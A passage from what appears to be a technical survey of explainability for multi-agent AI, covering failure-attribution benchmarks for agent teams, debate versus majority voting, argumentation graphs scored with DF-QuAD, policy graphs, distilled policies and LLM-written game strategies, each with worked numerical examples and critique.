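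A model can be much smaller still if it doesn't have to explain its answers. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on a graph that links each message to its neighbours and to other messages from the same agent. The network identifies faulty agents and types of error, but not the steps where errors occurred. On new logs from the benchmark it was trained on, it scored 74.2 out of 100 for identifying agents, using a measure that penalises both missing faulty agents and wrongly flagging others. On Who&When, it scored 37.9, and several language models did better. It gives no reasons, so a developer who doubts its answer has to read the log.

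### What the log leaves out

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. That input can affect which agent is to blame. For example, if the harness cut the word "current" from the Planner's request before the Searcher saw it, the Searcher acted reasonably in looking at last year's list.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed the 184 cases in Who&When and concluded that developers couldn't reliably assign blame from the outputs alone in at least 21% of them. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. One of the systems is SWE-Agent, a single software-repair agent whose parts make separate decisions. The records include every prompt, the tool results, the agents' configuration and the system's code. The researchers can also restart a run from any point.

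They then gave the records to a program that can look up whichever parts it needs, and removed some of the information to see how much it mattered:

| What the program could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Having the inputs helped most in finding the step that caused the failure. A company that wants to understand its agents' failures should therefore save every prompt exactly as the model received it. Unlike most measures that improve explanations, this doesn't make the agents less capable.

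In these tests, the program had the correct answer to the team's task. Without that answer, it identified the right step in only 26% of cases, even with the full records. These records contain only text and code that a person can read, and the program still usually named the wrong step, so failure attribution would remain difficult even if nobody needed to know what happened inside the networks.

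### Corrections that nobody runs

By definition, a step is decisive if correcting it makes the run succeed. Most methods never test this by rerunning with the step corrected. In DCFA and EMFA, a language model only estimates what would have happened.

Xia and colleagues do the same in their method, AgentLocate. One model selects the agent that probably caused the failure, and three others review the choice and vote, with votes weighted by stated confidence. The researchers use the result to train the first model further. With a small model as the judge, AgentLocate identified the right agent in 69.1% of its test logs from generated teams and the right step in 38.1%. But nobody reran a corrected step to see whether the team would have succeeded.

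The labels in Who&When have the same weakness. The three experts read the logs and judged which correction would have made the run succeed. A high score on this benchmark therefore means that a method agrees with the experts, who could be wrong about what the agents would have done.

Xia and colleagues defend their choice by noting that reruns can be unstable. Changing one step may also change later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate.

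A rerun can also succeed by chance. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in 30% of its attempts. If a researcher makes a useless correction at each of three steps and reruns the team once per correction, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is about 66% ($1 - 0.7^3$). If one does, she would label a harmless step as decisive. AgenTracer's published procedure stops at the first success, so some of its training labels are probably wrong for this reason. Running every correction 20 times would solve most of the problem, but it would take 20 times as much compute.

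Reruns also helped only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their program restart runs to test the steps it had flagged as possible causes, it found the right step in 33.3% of the 220 runs, up from 30.3%. The program tested only flagged steps, so a rerun could hardly help if the decisive step wasn't among them.

Relying on imagined corrections may make developers especially likely to blame late-acting agents wrongly. Xia and colleagues found that the methods they tested often wrongly attributed failures to agents that check or retrieve information, because earlier mistakes first become visible in those agents' work. These agents were also among those most often at fault, so developers can't simply dismiss results that implicate them.

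### When several agents share the blame

In the shipping example so far, only the Searcher has been at fault. But one person could reasonably blame the Planner at step 1 for not specifying which price list to use, and another might blame it at step 5 for passing on a price without checking its date.

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that disagreement over which step caused a failure is normal, because people have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code, so they fault different steps.

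Three paid experts independently went through 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

This is a serious problem for any benchmark with a single right answer, although the figures probably overstate it. The experts could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert would mark many that a lenient one let pass, even if both agreed on the worst mistake. Annotators agreed more in TraceElephant, where they had to choose a single step. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent.

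People who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts if they use different definitions. Chen and colleagues don't blame the first mistake if a later agent had the job of catching it. So if the Planner was instructed to check every source, they would blame step 5, whereas Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame step 2. The same answer about the same log could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

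MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, accepts several answers about which step caused a failure. It ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, then runs a model three times and ranks the steps by how often the model chose them. The score is 1 if the model's ranking matches the experts' and falls when important steps appear too low. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the logs from generated teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31, respectively. Combining models from different companies usually worked better than running one model several times.

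In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at failure attribution than the earlier results suggested, and that the fault lay with the benchmarks. They have a point, since a model that names step 1 in the shipping example isn't talking nonsense. But their score is also much more forgiving. Suppose all three experts mark step 2 and only one marks step 5. In the simplest version of the score, a model that ranks step 5 first and step 2 second still gets 0.80:

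$$\frac{1/\log_2 2 + 3/\log_2 3}{3/\log_2 2 + 1/\log_2 3} \approx 0.80.$$

The same model would get no credit on Who&When if step 2 were the official answer. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from better models rather than easier marking.

A short list of agents that could have caused the failure may be enough for someone who only wants to repair the team. She can make the Searcher check dates in one version and the Planner check sources in another, run each version many times, and keep whichever change works, or both. She needs to identify a single agent only if somebody has to answer for the mistake. If the Searcher and the Planner come from different companies, who pays the missing €60 depends on which agent was supposed to check the date, and rerunning the team can't determine that.

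## Letting a language model argue and a formula decide

The agents in the shipping example divided the work among themselves. In a *debate*, by contrast, several language models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. After a few rounds, a program usually takes the most common answer as the verdict. Even if two agents change their minds after a third points out a mistake, the argument may not have decided the verdict. They may have switched because the others outnumbered them, or the winning answer may have had a majority before the debate began.

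### Debate or a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much the arguing contributes. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They then compared the most common answer before debate with the most common answer after several kinds of debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
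|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best kind of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same kind of debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat every kind of debate on average. With Qwen, voting got 99% right on arithmetic and the best debate got 76%, but the two were about level on the other six tests combined. The result for Llama is more convincing because voting was ahead on six of the seven tests.

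Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. If all five agents hold the same belief, three of the five answers will be right on average. The urn then holds 9 right balls out of 15, which is 0.6 again. A particular debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but if $p_t$ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then on average

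$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{beliefs in round } t-1] = p_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Voting, by contrast, does improve accuracy. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right about 68% of the time.

The proof requires each agent to read answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, which is the point in dispute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with one by Hu and colleagues, who start from different assumptions and find conditions under which debate beats a vote.

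Several replies from 2026 try to make agents do more than count votes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, start the debate with more varied answers and train agents to state their confidence and use that of others. They report better results than ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can also improve how agents criticise what they read, which would move their beliefs towards the truth.

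Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found that even ordinary debate can beat voting. Debate among four agents averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%. These leads are fragile, and more than three quarters of Qwen's lead came from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%.

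Zhao and colleagues separate the difference in results between debate and voting into gains and losses. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on 12 of the other 30, at least one agent had the right answer but was outvoted. If debate corrects 6 of those 12 and 1 of the 18 that no agent had right, but gets 3 of the 70 wrong, it answers 4 more questions correctly than the vote. The balance depends on the task and the model, so they don't conclude that debate is generally better.

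They also tested whether the arguments themselves matter. They took correct and incorrect reasoning from recorded debates, deleted every mention of the answer and matched the texts for length. Both models leaned more towards the right answer after the correct reasoning than after the incorrect reasoning, so these models respond to reasons as well as to numbers. But this is an average effect, so a reader of one transcript still can't tell whether reasons or numbers changed a particular agent's answer.

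### A formula for weighing arguments

With a fixed formula for weighing the arguments, there is no such doubt about the last step. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* has four parts,

$$\mathcal{Q} = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}^-, \mathcal{R}^+, \tau \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is a set of arguments, $\mathcal{R}^-$ records which arguments attack which, and $\mathcal{R}^+$ records which support which. The function $\tau$ gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1.

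When the worker calls out that there is glass on the floor by bay 6, the claim is that Robot 2 should avoid the bay, and it starts with a score of 0.5. The worker's warning supports the claim with a score of 0.8. The argument that a detour will make a late order miss its truck attacks it with a score of 0.6.

A rule called DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") computes how strong the claim is in the end. It first combines all attacks on the claim into one number $v_a$ and all supports into another, $v_s$. If the arguments on one side have strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, their combined strength is

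$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i),$$

or 0 if there are none. With $v_0$ as the claim's starting score, its final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a, \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the support exceeds the attack by 0.2, so the claim ends at $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Without the attack, it would end at $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. A second attack of 0.5 would bring the combined attack to $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, which cancels the support and leaves the claim at 0.5.

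Arguments can also attack or support other arguments. The calculation then starts with the arguments that no others attack or support, and works towards the claim. If someone objects that the truck doesn't leave for two hours, and this objection scores 0.5, the score of the argument about the late order falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This raises the claim's score to 0.75.

DF-QuAD is one of several such rules, and the choice of rule can change the decision. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) also describes the quadratic energy rule, in which small leads count for much less. If the claim about bay 6 had started at 0.45, DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.56 and the quadratic energy rule only to 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, Robot 2 would avoid the glass under one rule and drive through it under the other. A complete explanation therefore has to include the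 rule, and somebody has to justify choosing it.

### A model that argues both sides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model supply the arguments and the scores. The system decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also argues for and against each of these, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
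2. The model scores how convincing each argument is. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. For comparison, the same models also answered directly, gave only a confidence estimate, or wrote a chain of thought first. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with the shallow version of the argument graph.

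| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Confidence estimate only | 79% | 74% | 71% |
| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's estimate | 81% | 74% | 71% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't compromise accuracy. That is fair for the version that starts from the model's estimate, since with 500 claims a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. But this version is hardly more accurate than the estimate alone, so the arguments add little to a number the model gives without reasons. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy is five to nine points lower than the estimate's. The deeper graphs recovered some of this loss (78%, 67% and 65%). GPT-4o, a larger model, had the same problem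 on MedClaim, where its own estimate was 83% accurate and the neutral start 74%.

So the version whose arguments fully explain the verdict is the least accurate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write or score arguments better.

One published example shows how much the starting score can matter. The claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final strength is 0.75. With a starting score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given about 0.58. If the example uses DF-QuAD, as the main experiments do, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the model had already given it a fairly high score before the formula took either argument into account.

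A user who disagrees with a verdict can change the graph. In another example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attack with a score of 0.9. The attack rested on a fallacy, and when a user lowered its score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true". This correction affects only that claim, so if the model uses the same fallacy again, somebody has to catch it again.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

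*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system called ArgEval. A language model reads policy documents once and turns them into a general argument graph for each available option. The system uses the same graphs for every case, so a correction to one graph also applies to later cases.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model read four clinical guidelines and listed 179 treatments, which the researchers narrowed down to nine. The model then wrote arguments for and against each treatment, scored them and attached conditions. One argument against surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of general fitness. For a new patient, the model only extracts facts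 such as age and tumour location from the description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment from the remaining arguments.

The 360 test patients were invented to cover every combination of a few values for age, fitness, tumour location, sex and one genetic marker. An algorithm that the researchers developed with an oncologist labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels. The table shows the share of scores that matched these labels for ArgEval and two other methods.

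| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New argument graph for every patient, best of four versions | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The best version of ArgEval is competitive, and every version generated less than half as much text as any of the alternatives. But performance varies enormously between versions, and a hospital would need labelled cases to choose between them. The versions in which the model set each treatment's starting score did particularly badly. The model's estimate had helped with single claims, but here the model makes it before it receives any information about the patient.

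The measure is also lenient. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If the end points count, a program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. The researchers also measured how well the methods ranked the treatments, and the best version did well on this measure too, scoring 0.977 out of 1. A program that gave every treatment the same score would gain nothing from those ties in the ranking.

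Dejl and colleagues then corrected a version that had matched 80.1% of the labels. For one patient, it had ranked surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy too high. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two definitions so that the model would treat a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, as ruling out surgery. The match rate on all patients rose to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 labels.

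That is a large improvement from one correction, but the test made it easy because a third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a single clarification could help up to 120 of them. Real patients vary more. A mistaken correction would apply just as widely, so somebody should rerun earlier cases before accepting any correction.

### Arguments from several models

Several models can also contribute to the same graph. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, outlines two ways to do this but doesn't test them. In the first, agents take turns adding arguments and responding to what the others have added. In the second, each agent builds its own graph, and a program merges the graphs or combines the resulting rankings. For instance, a model with expertise in infections could supply one part of a graph and a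 model with expertise in asthma another.

Merging requires recognising when two arguments are the same. Suppose two models both mention the glass by bay 6 and both score the argument at 0.8. If the program treats these as separate supports, their combined strength is 0.96, and the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.68 without any new evidence, because both models are relying on the same worker. Averaging can hide disagreement, since a user who sees only an average of 0.6 won't know that one model scored the late order at 0.9 and another at 0.3.

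### What the graph leaves unexplained

Freedman and colleagues compare their graphs to decision trees and cite Rudin's point that readable models provide their own faithful explanations. This is true of the final calculation. The verdict on bay 6 follows from three scores and a rule, so anyone can redo the calculation. But anyone could also redo the calculation in Cicero's formula, whose inputs came from neural networks.

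A technician can't tell from the graph why the warning scored 0.8. Suppose the prompt also contained a remark that the supervisor would prefer a detour. The model might then score the warning at 0.9 and the late order at 0.3, which would raise the claim to 0.8. The graph would contain two sensible arguments, with no mention of the supervisor's preference. This is the same problem as with the professor's opinion about Mars, except that the influence is now hidden in the scores.

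The technician can test for this by deleting the remark and having the model score the arguments again. She can also reverse the claim to "Robot 2 should drive past bay 6", so that the warning attacks it and the late order supports it. If the model scores the arguments on their merits, their scores should stay at 0.8 and 0.6, and the new claim should end at 0.4, which is 1 minus the original claim's 0.6. If the scores change a lot, the model was probably fitting them to a verdict it already favoured.

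The size of the graphs is another difficulty. If every argument has one support and one attack, a graph has 7 arguments at depth two and 63 at depth five. Dejl and colleagues stopped at depth two partly so that users would have less to read, but a doctor comparing nine treatments still has nine graphs to read. A program can pick out the most influential arguments, but this leaves out the rest. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Dejl and colleagues tested whether people could follow the graphs.

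### Changing a score and recomputing

Supporters of these methods have a good partial answer, which is that a user doesn't need to know where a score came from to dispute it. If she thinks the model gave the late order too much weight, she can lower the order's score from 0.6 to 0.2, which raises the claim's score from 0.6 to 0.8. She could also tell an ordinary language model that the order isn't important, but she couldn't work out in advance how that would affect its answer.

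Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, such a change never moves the verdict in the wrong direction. For example, raising the score of an argument for the claim can't weaken the claim. They also write that a change will have a measurable effect, but their proof doesn't guarantee this. If another attack already has a score of 1, the combined attack score stays at 1 whatever the user does to the late order. The quadratic energy rule has a stricter guarantee.

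A program can also work backwards from the verdict a user wants. Yin, Potyka and colleagues give each attack and support a weight, and compute how sensitive the claim is to each of these weights. If the attack in the example has weight $w$, the claim's strength is

$$\sigma = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.8 - 0.6\,w).$$

A user who wants a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.6 has to lower the weight from 1 to 0.5. For larger graphs, the program adjusts many weights in small steps, and it reached the desired strengths on artificial test graphs. This is useful for a film recommendation, where the user's taste is the standard. In medicine or lending, someone who has already made a decision could also use it to find weights that make the decision look reasoned.

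Whether a correction is an improvement depends on what the user knows. An oncologist can see that an argument for strong radiotherapy has too high a score for an elderly patient. The patient can change the same score and see the recommendation change, but she may not be able to tell whether the new score is better.

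## Readable strategies for games: copied from a network or written as code

An argument graph helps with one decision or one type of decision. An agent that plays a game needs a policy that covers every situation it might meet, which game theorists call a strategy. Researchers have tried to get readable strategies by watching an opaque network play and describing what it does, by training a small readable model to copy it, and by having a language model write the strategy as a program. The last two methods replace the network, while the first still relies on it to choose the actions.

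### Describing an agent from outside

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Neural agents can learn to play it well, but someone who sees an agent walk left with an onion can only guess why.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, explain such agents using only recordings of their behaviour. They recorded 1,500 games and replaced each game state with a short list of facts, such as what the agent is holding, whether the soup is ready and which move leads towards the nearest onion. Then they counted how often each action and each new state followed each list. These counts produce a *policy graph*, whose nodes are the lists of facts and whose links show the probabilities estimated from the counts.

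Next, a person guesses what the agent might want. A desire $d$ consists of a set of states and an action, for example handing over soup when standing at the serving counter with it. The intention $I_d(s)$ is the probability that an agent in state $s$ will go on to fulfil the desire. If it can't do so immediately, this is an average over the states that may come next:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, I_d(s').$$

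Suppose an agent holding soup walks to the counter with probability 0.8 and then delivers the soup with probability 0.95. Otherwise it goes elsewhere and then delivers with probability 0.5. Its intention to deliver is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$.

A program can use the graph to answer three questions. In one published case, an agent stands at a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hand:

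- *What do you intend to do?* The program lists every intention above a threshold that the user sets. Here it is to deliver soup, at 0.82.
- *How?* The program repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention. The agent will pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over.
- *Why this action now?* The program computes how much the action raises the intention. Picking up the soup has a 99% chance of an expected increase of 0.01.

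The last answer is hardly a reason because of how intention is defined. An intention is already an average over what the agent usually does next, so the more predictable an action is, the less it can raise that number and the weaker the reason for taking it.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure *interpretability* as the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention above the threshold. *Reliability* is the average probability that the agent fulfils an intention the graph attributes to it. A higher threshold improves reliability but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. In a different kitchen, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time, apparently because they were idle the rest of the time.

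Reliability means little on its own, because an agent that pressed random buttons also scored well on it. Less than 0.1% of the time, that agent ended up in states where almost any sequence of moves would fulfil a desire, and this was enough to give it a good score. The result also shows how little this definition of intention requires, since even a crate on a conveyor belt would have a strong intention to reach the end.

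Another check is to have the graph play the game, choosing actions by its own probabilities. In one kitchen, a trained agent and its partner earned about 108 points. With the simplest list of facts, the graph earned nothing, but it did about as well as the agent once the list included the partner's position. (The signs in the published table seem to be reversed. Otherwise, by the paper's formula, the simple graph would have exactly doubled the score.) Interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the lists, so a graph can do well on both measures and still lack a fact that the agent's decisions depend on.

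Policy graphs can still reveal problems that a score does not. One pair of agents looked competent, earning about 102 points in a kitchen with separate halves. The graph showed that one agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires, and that its partner did all the work.

But the user has to guess the desires, and the graph contains only what happened in the recordings. If every "urgent" message that Robot 2 received was also the first one sent, the graph couldn't show whether urgency or order was the cause, and the technician would still need a counterfactual test.

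### Copying a network into a tree

Rudin objects that imitations sometimes differ from the model they are meant to explain. This does not matter if the imitation makes the decisions itself, but making it play well is still difficult.

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a small model to choose the same action as the network in every recorded state. Suppose a decision tree is trained on recordings of a network steering a robot down the middle of an aisle. The recordings contain no examples of the robot close to a shelf, because the network never steers it there. If the tree makes a small mistake and the robot drifts towards a shelf, the tree has no training examples of how to correct its course.

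A method called DAgger corrects the data. The tree chooses the actions, and the network labels every state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. A program adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. The data now includes the states near the shelf because the tree's mistakes led there.

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, also gives each state a weight according to how costly a mistake would be:

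$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the network's expected result from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is its expected result if it takes action $a$ first. In an open aisle, $V^*$ might be 10 and $Q^*$ for the worst action 9.8, which gives a weight of 0.2. At the edge of a loading dock, they might be 10 and −50, which gives a weight of 60. A tree limited to eight questions will then use most of them on the dock.

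Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used such methods to produce about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were ordinary decision trees, decision trees that combine several inputs in a single test, linear formulas and very small neural networks.

One linear policy they print is for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position $x$ and velocity $v$, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

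$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\
\text{coast:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63 \\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car rolling left with $v = -0.02$ gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. If it rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The strategy is roughly to push in the direction the car is already rolling. The arithmetic is easy, but most readers would have to try a few values to see this strategy.

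Kohler and colleagues measured readability without asking people. They rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each calculation spelled out, and measured the time the program took to make one decision and its size in bytes. The time stands in for how hard it is to work through one decision, and the size for how hard it is to read the whole policy, which are the two sides of Lipton's simulatability.

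The type of policy that best balanced readability and score depended on the task. A small neural network was best for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for the table-tennis game Pong. In Pong, only fairly simple policies won, possibly because a small model has less capacity to learn accidental patterns from the data.

None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 possible actions. It has the most actions of any task, though Breakout has more inputs, at 452. The test wasn't exhaustive, since the trees could have at most 256 end points and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games. A bigger tree might solve Seaquest, though at some size it would stop being readable.

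Simplified input also helped the policies succeed in Pong. They received the positions of objects instead of the picture on the screen, which reduced the input to 20 numbers. These are the meaningful features that Rudin's argument requires, and other software had to supply them to the tree.

Size in bytes and decision time in seconds are rather crude measures of readability. Changing `s[7]` to `ball_height` makes a program easier to read but also increases its size. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by comparing them with earlier work. Trees are more readable than neural networks when measured by decision time, as user studies found, but small networks can be more readable than trees when measured by size, as Lipton had suggested. If both results count as confirmation, it's hard to see what result would have counted against the measures.

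Better evidence for keeping policies small comes from formal verification, in which a solver proves that a policy never does something in a given range of situations, such as pushing a spacecraft downwards when it is near the ground. The time needed for these proofs grew steeply with the size of the network.

### A strategy written by a language model

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write strategies as Python programs instead of copying them from a neural network. They adapted an older method, policy-space response oracles, which builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a neural network to beat the current ones.

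One of their games is rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, in which a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. The method starts with a simple program and repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Every program plays every other, and the average results go into a payoff table.
2. A solver computes an *equilibrium mixture*, which gives each program a probability such that no program in the table can beat the mixture on average.
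3. The language model receives a prompt with the rules, the required format and the code of opponents from the table, or a summary of how they play.
4. It writes a program that should beat the mixture.
5. The new program plays against the mixture. In the basic form of refinement, if it loses on average, the model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.
6. The program joins the collection.

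Suppose the collection contains three programs that always throw rock, always throw paper and always throw scissors. The equilibrium mixture picks each with probability one third. A language model that reads their code can see that all three repeat themselves, so it might write a program that beats the opponent's last throw. Counting wins minus losses, the new payoff table is:

| Result for the row program | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Beat last throw |
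|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −999 |
| Always paper | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −999 |
| Always scissors | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −999 |
| Beat last throw | 999 | 999 | 999 | 0 |

The new program's first throw is random, so it wins 999 throws on average. The mixture now consists entirely of "beat last throw". If the next prompt contains only that program, the model may write one that exploits it. After throwing rock, the exploiting program throws scissors, because "beat last throw" will throw paper, and so on. This wins almost every throw against "beat last throw" but only breaks even against "always rock".

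Hennes and colleagues suspect that such narrow programs explain one of their results. With the same refinement step, the final strategies scored 122.1 on the study's main measure when the prompt contained the code of the five highest-ranked opponents, but −125.8 when it contained only the code of opponents with enough weight in the mixture.

They also tried the method without refinement and with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model changes many programs in parallel and keeps building on the ones that score well.

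### What the scores measure

The *exploitability* of a strategy $\pi$ is the most that any opponent could win against it on average:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi),$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the opponent's average result. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1,000, because "always paper" beats it every time. Throwing at random has an exploitability of zero, but it doesn't win against anyone either, not even "always rock".

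Nobody can try every possible opponent. Hennes and colleagues therefore used 43 programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions and took the worst average loss to any of them. This is only a lower limit on the true exploitability, since an opponent outside the 43 might win more. Their main score subtracts this loss from the average result against all 43:

| Player | Average result | Worst loss | Score |
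|---|---|---|---|
| Code, best version | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model choosing every throw (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Older language model choosing every throw (Chinchilla, 70 billion) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Neural network trained with the older method | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

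The code plays about as well as the smaller language model and clearly worse than the older, larger one. However, a language model that chooses every throw has to run 1,000 times per match, while a finished program doesn't need a language model. For many uses, avoiding those runs would justify a score 30 points lower.

The comparison with the neural network is much less informative. A player who throws at random scores about zero, so the network, at −532.1, learned to play worse than chance. Contextual regret minimisation became a strong player by training against itself, so the network's low score reflects how this network was trained more than how neural policies perform in general.

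The score of 122.1 also belongs to the best of 14 versions of the method, which Hennes and colleagues compared on the same 43 opponents used to calculate that score. Some of this version's lead over the others may be luck.

The other game was Leduc poker, which has six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, a third card lies face up for the second round of betting, and a match lasts 100 hands. The three opponents were a near-equilibrium strategy from the CFR+ solver, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can.

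| Player | Against the solver | Against "always call" | Against "always fold" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| Solver (CFR+) | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |
| Neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | −45.0 |

The code beats the solver's score, but only because of one very weak opponent, "always call". Without that opponent, the solver would lead by 28.7 to 14.4. The solver plays an equilibrium strategy, which is designed to be safe against every opponent rather than to exploit weak ones. The programs adapt to their opponent over the 100 hands, which is a strength, but a test with three opponents can't show how well this works against a good player.

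Both games are small enough to describe in a few lines. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for games like Stratego or StarCraft, where a description of the situation alone might not fit into the prompt. So readable programs can play two small games well, but nobody has yet compared them with a strong neural player under the same conditions.

### Thirty-two predictors and a fifth power

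The rock-paper-scissors program with the best average result scored 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. It contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw. One finds the move that usually followed the last eight moves, another predicts that the opponent will copy the program's last throw, and several estimate what the opponent expects the program to do.

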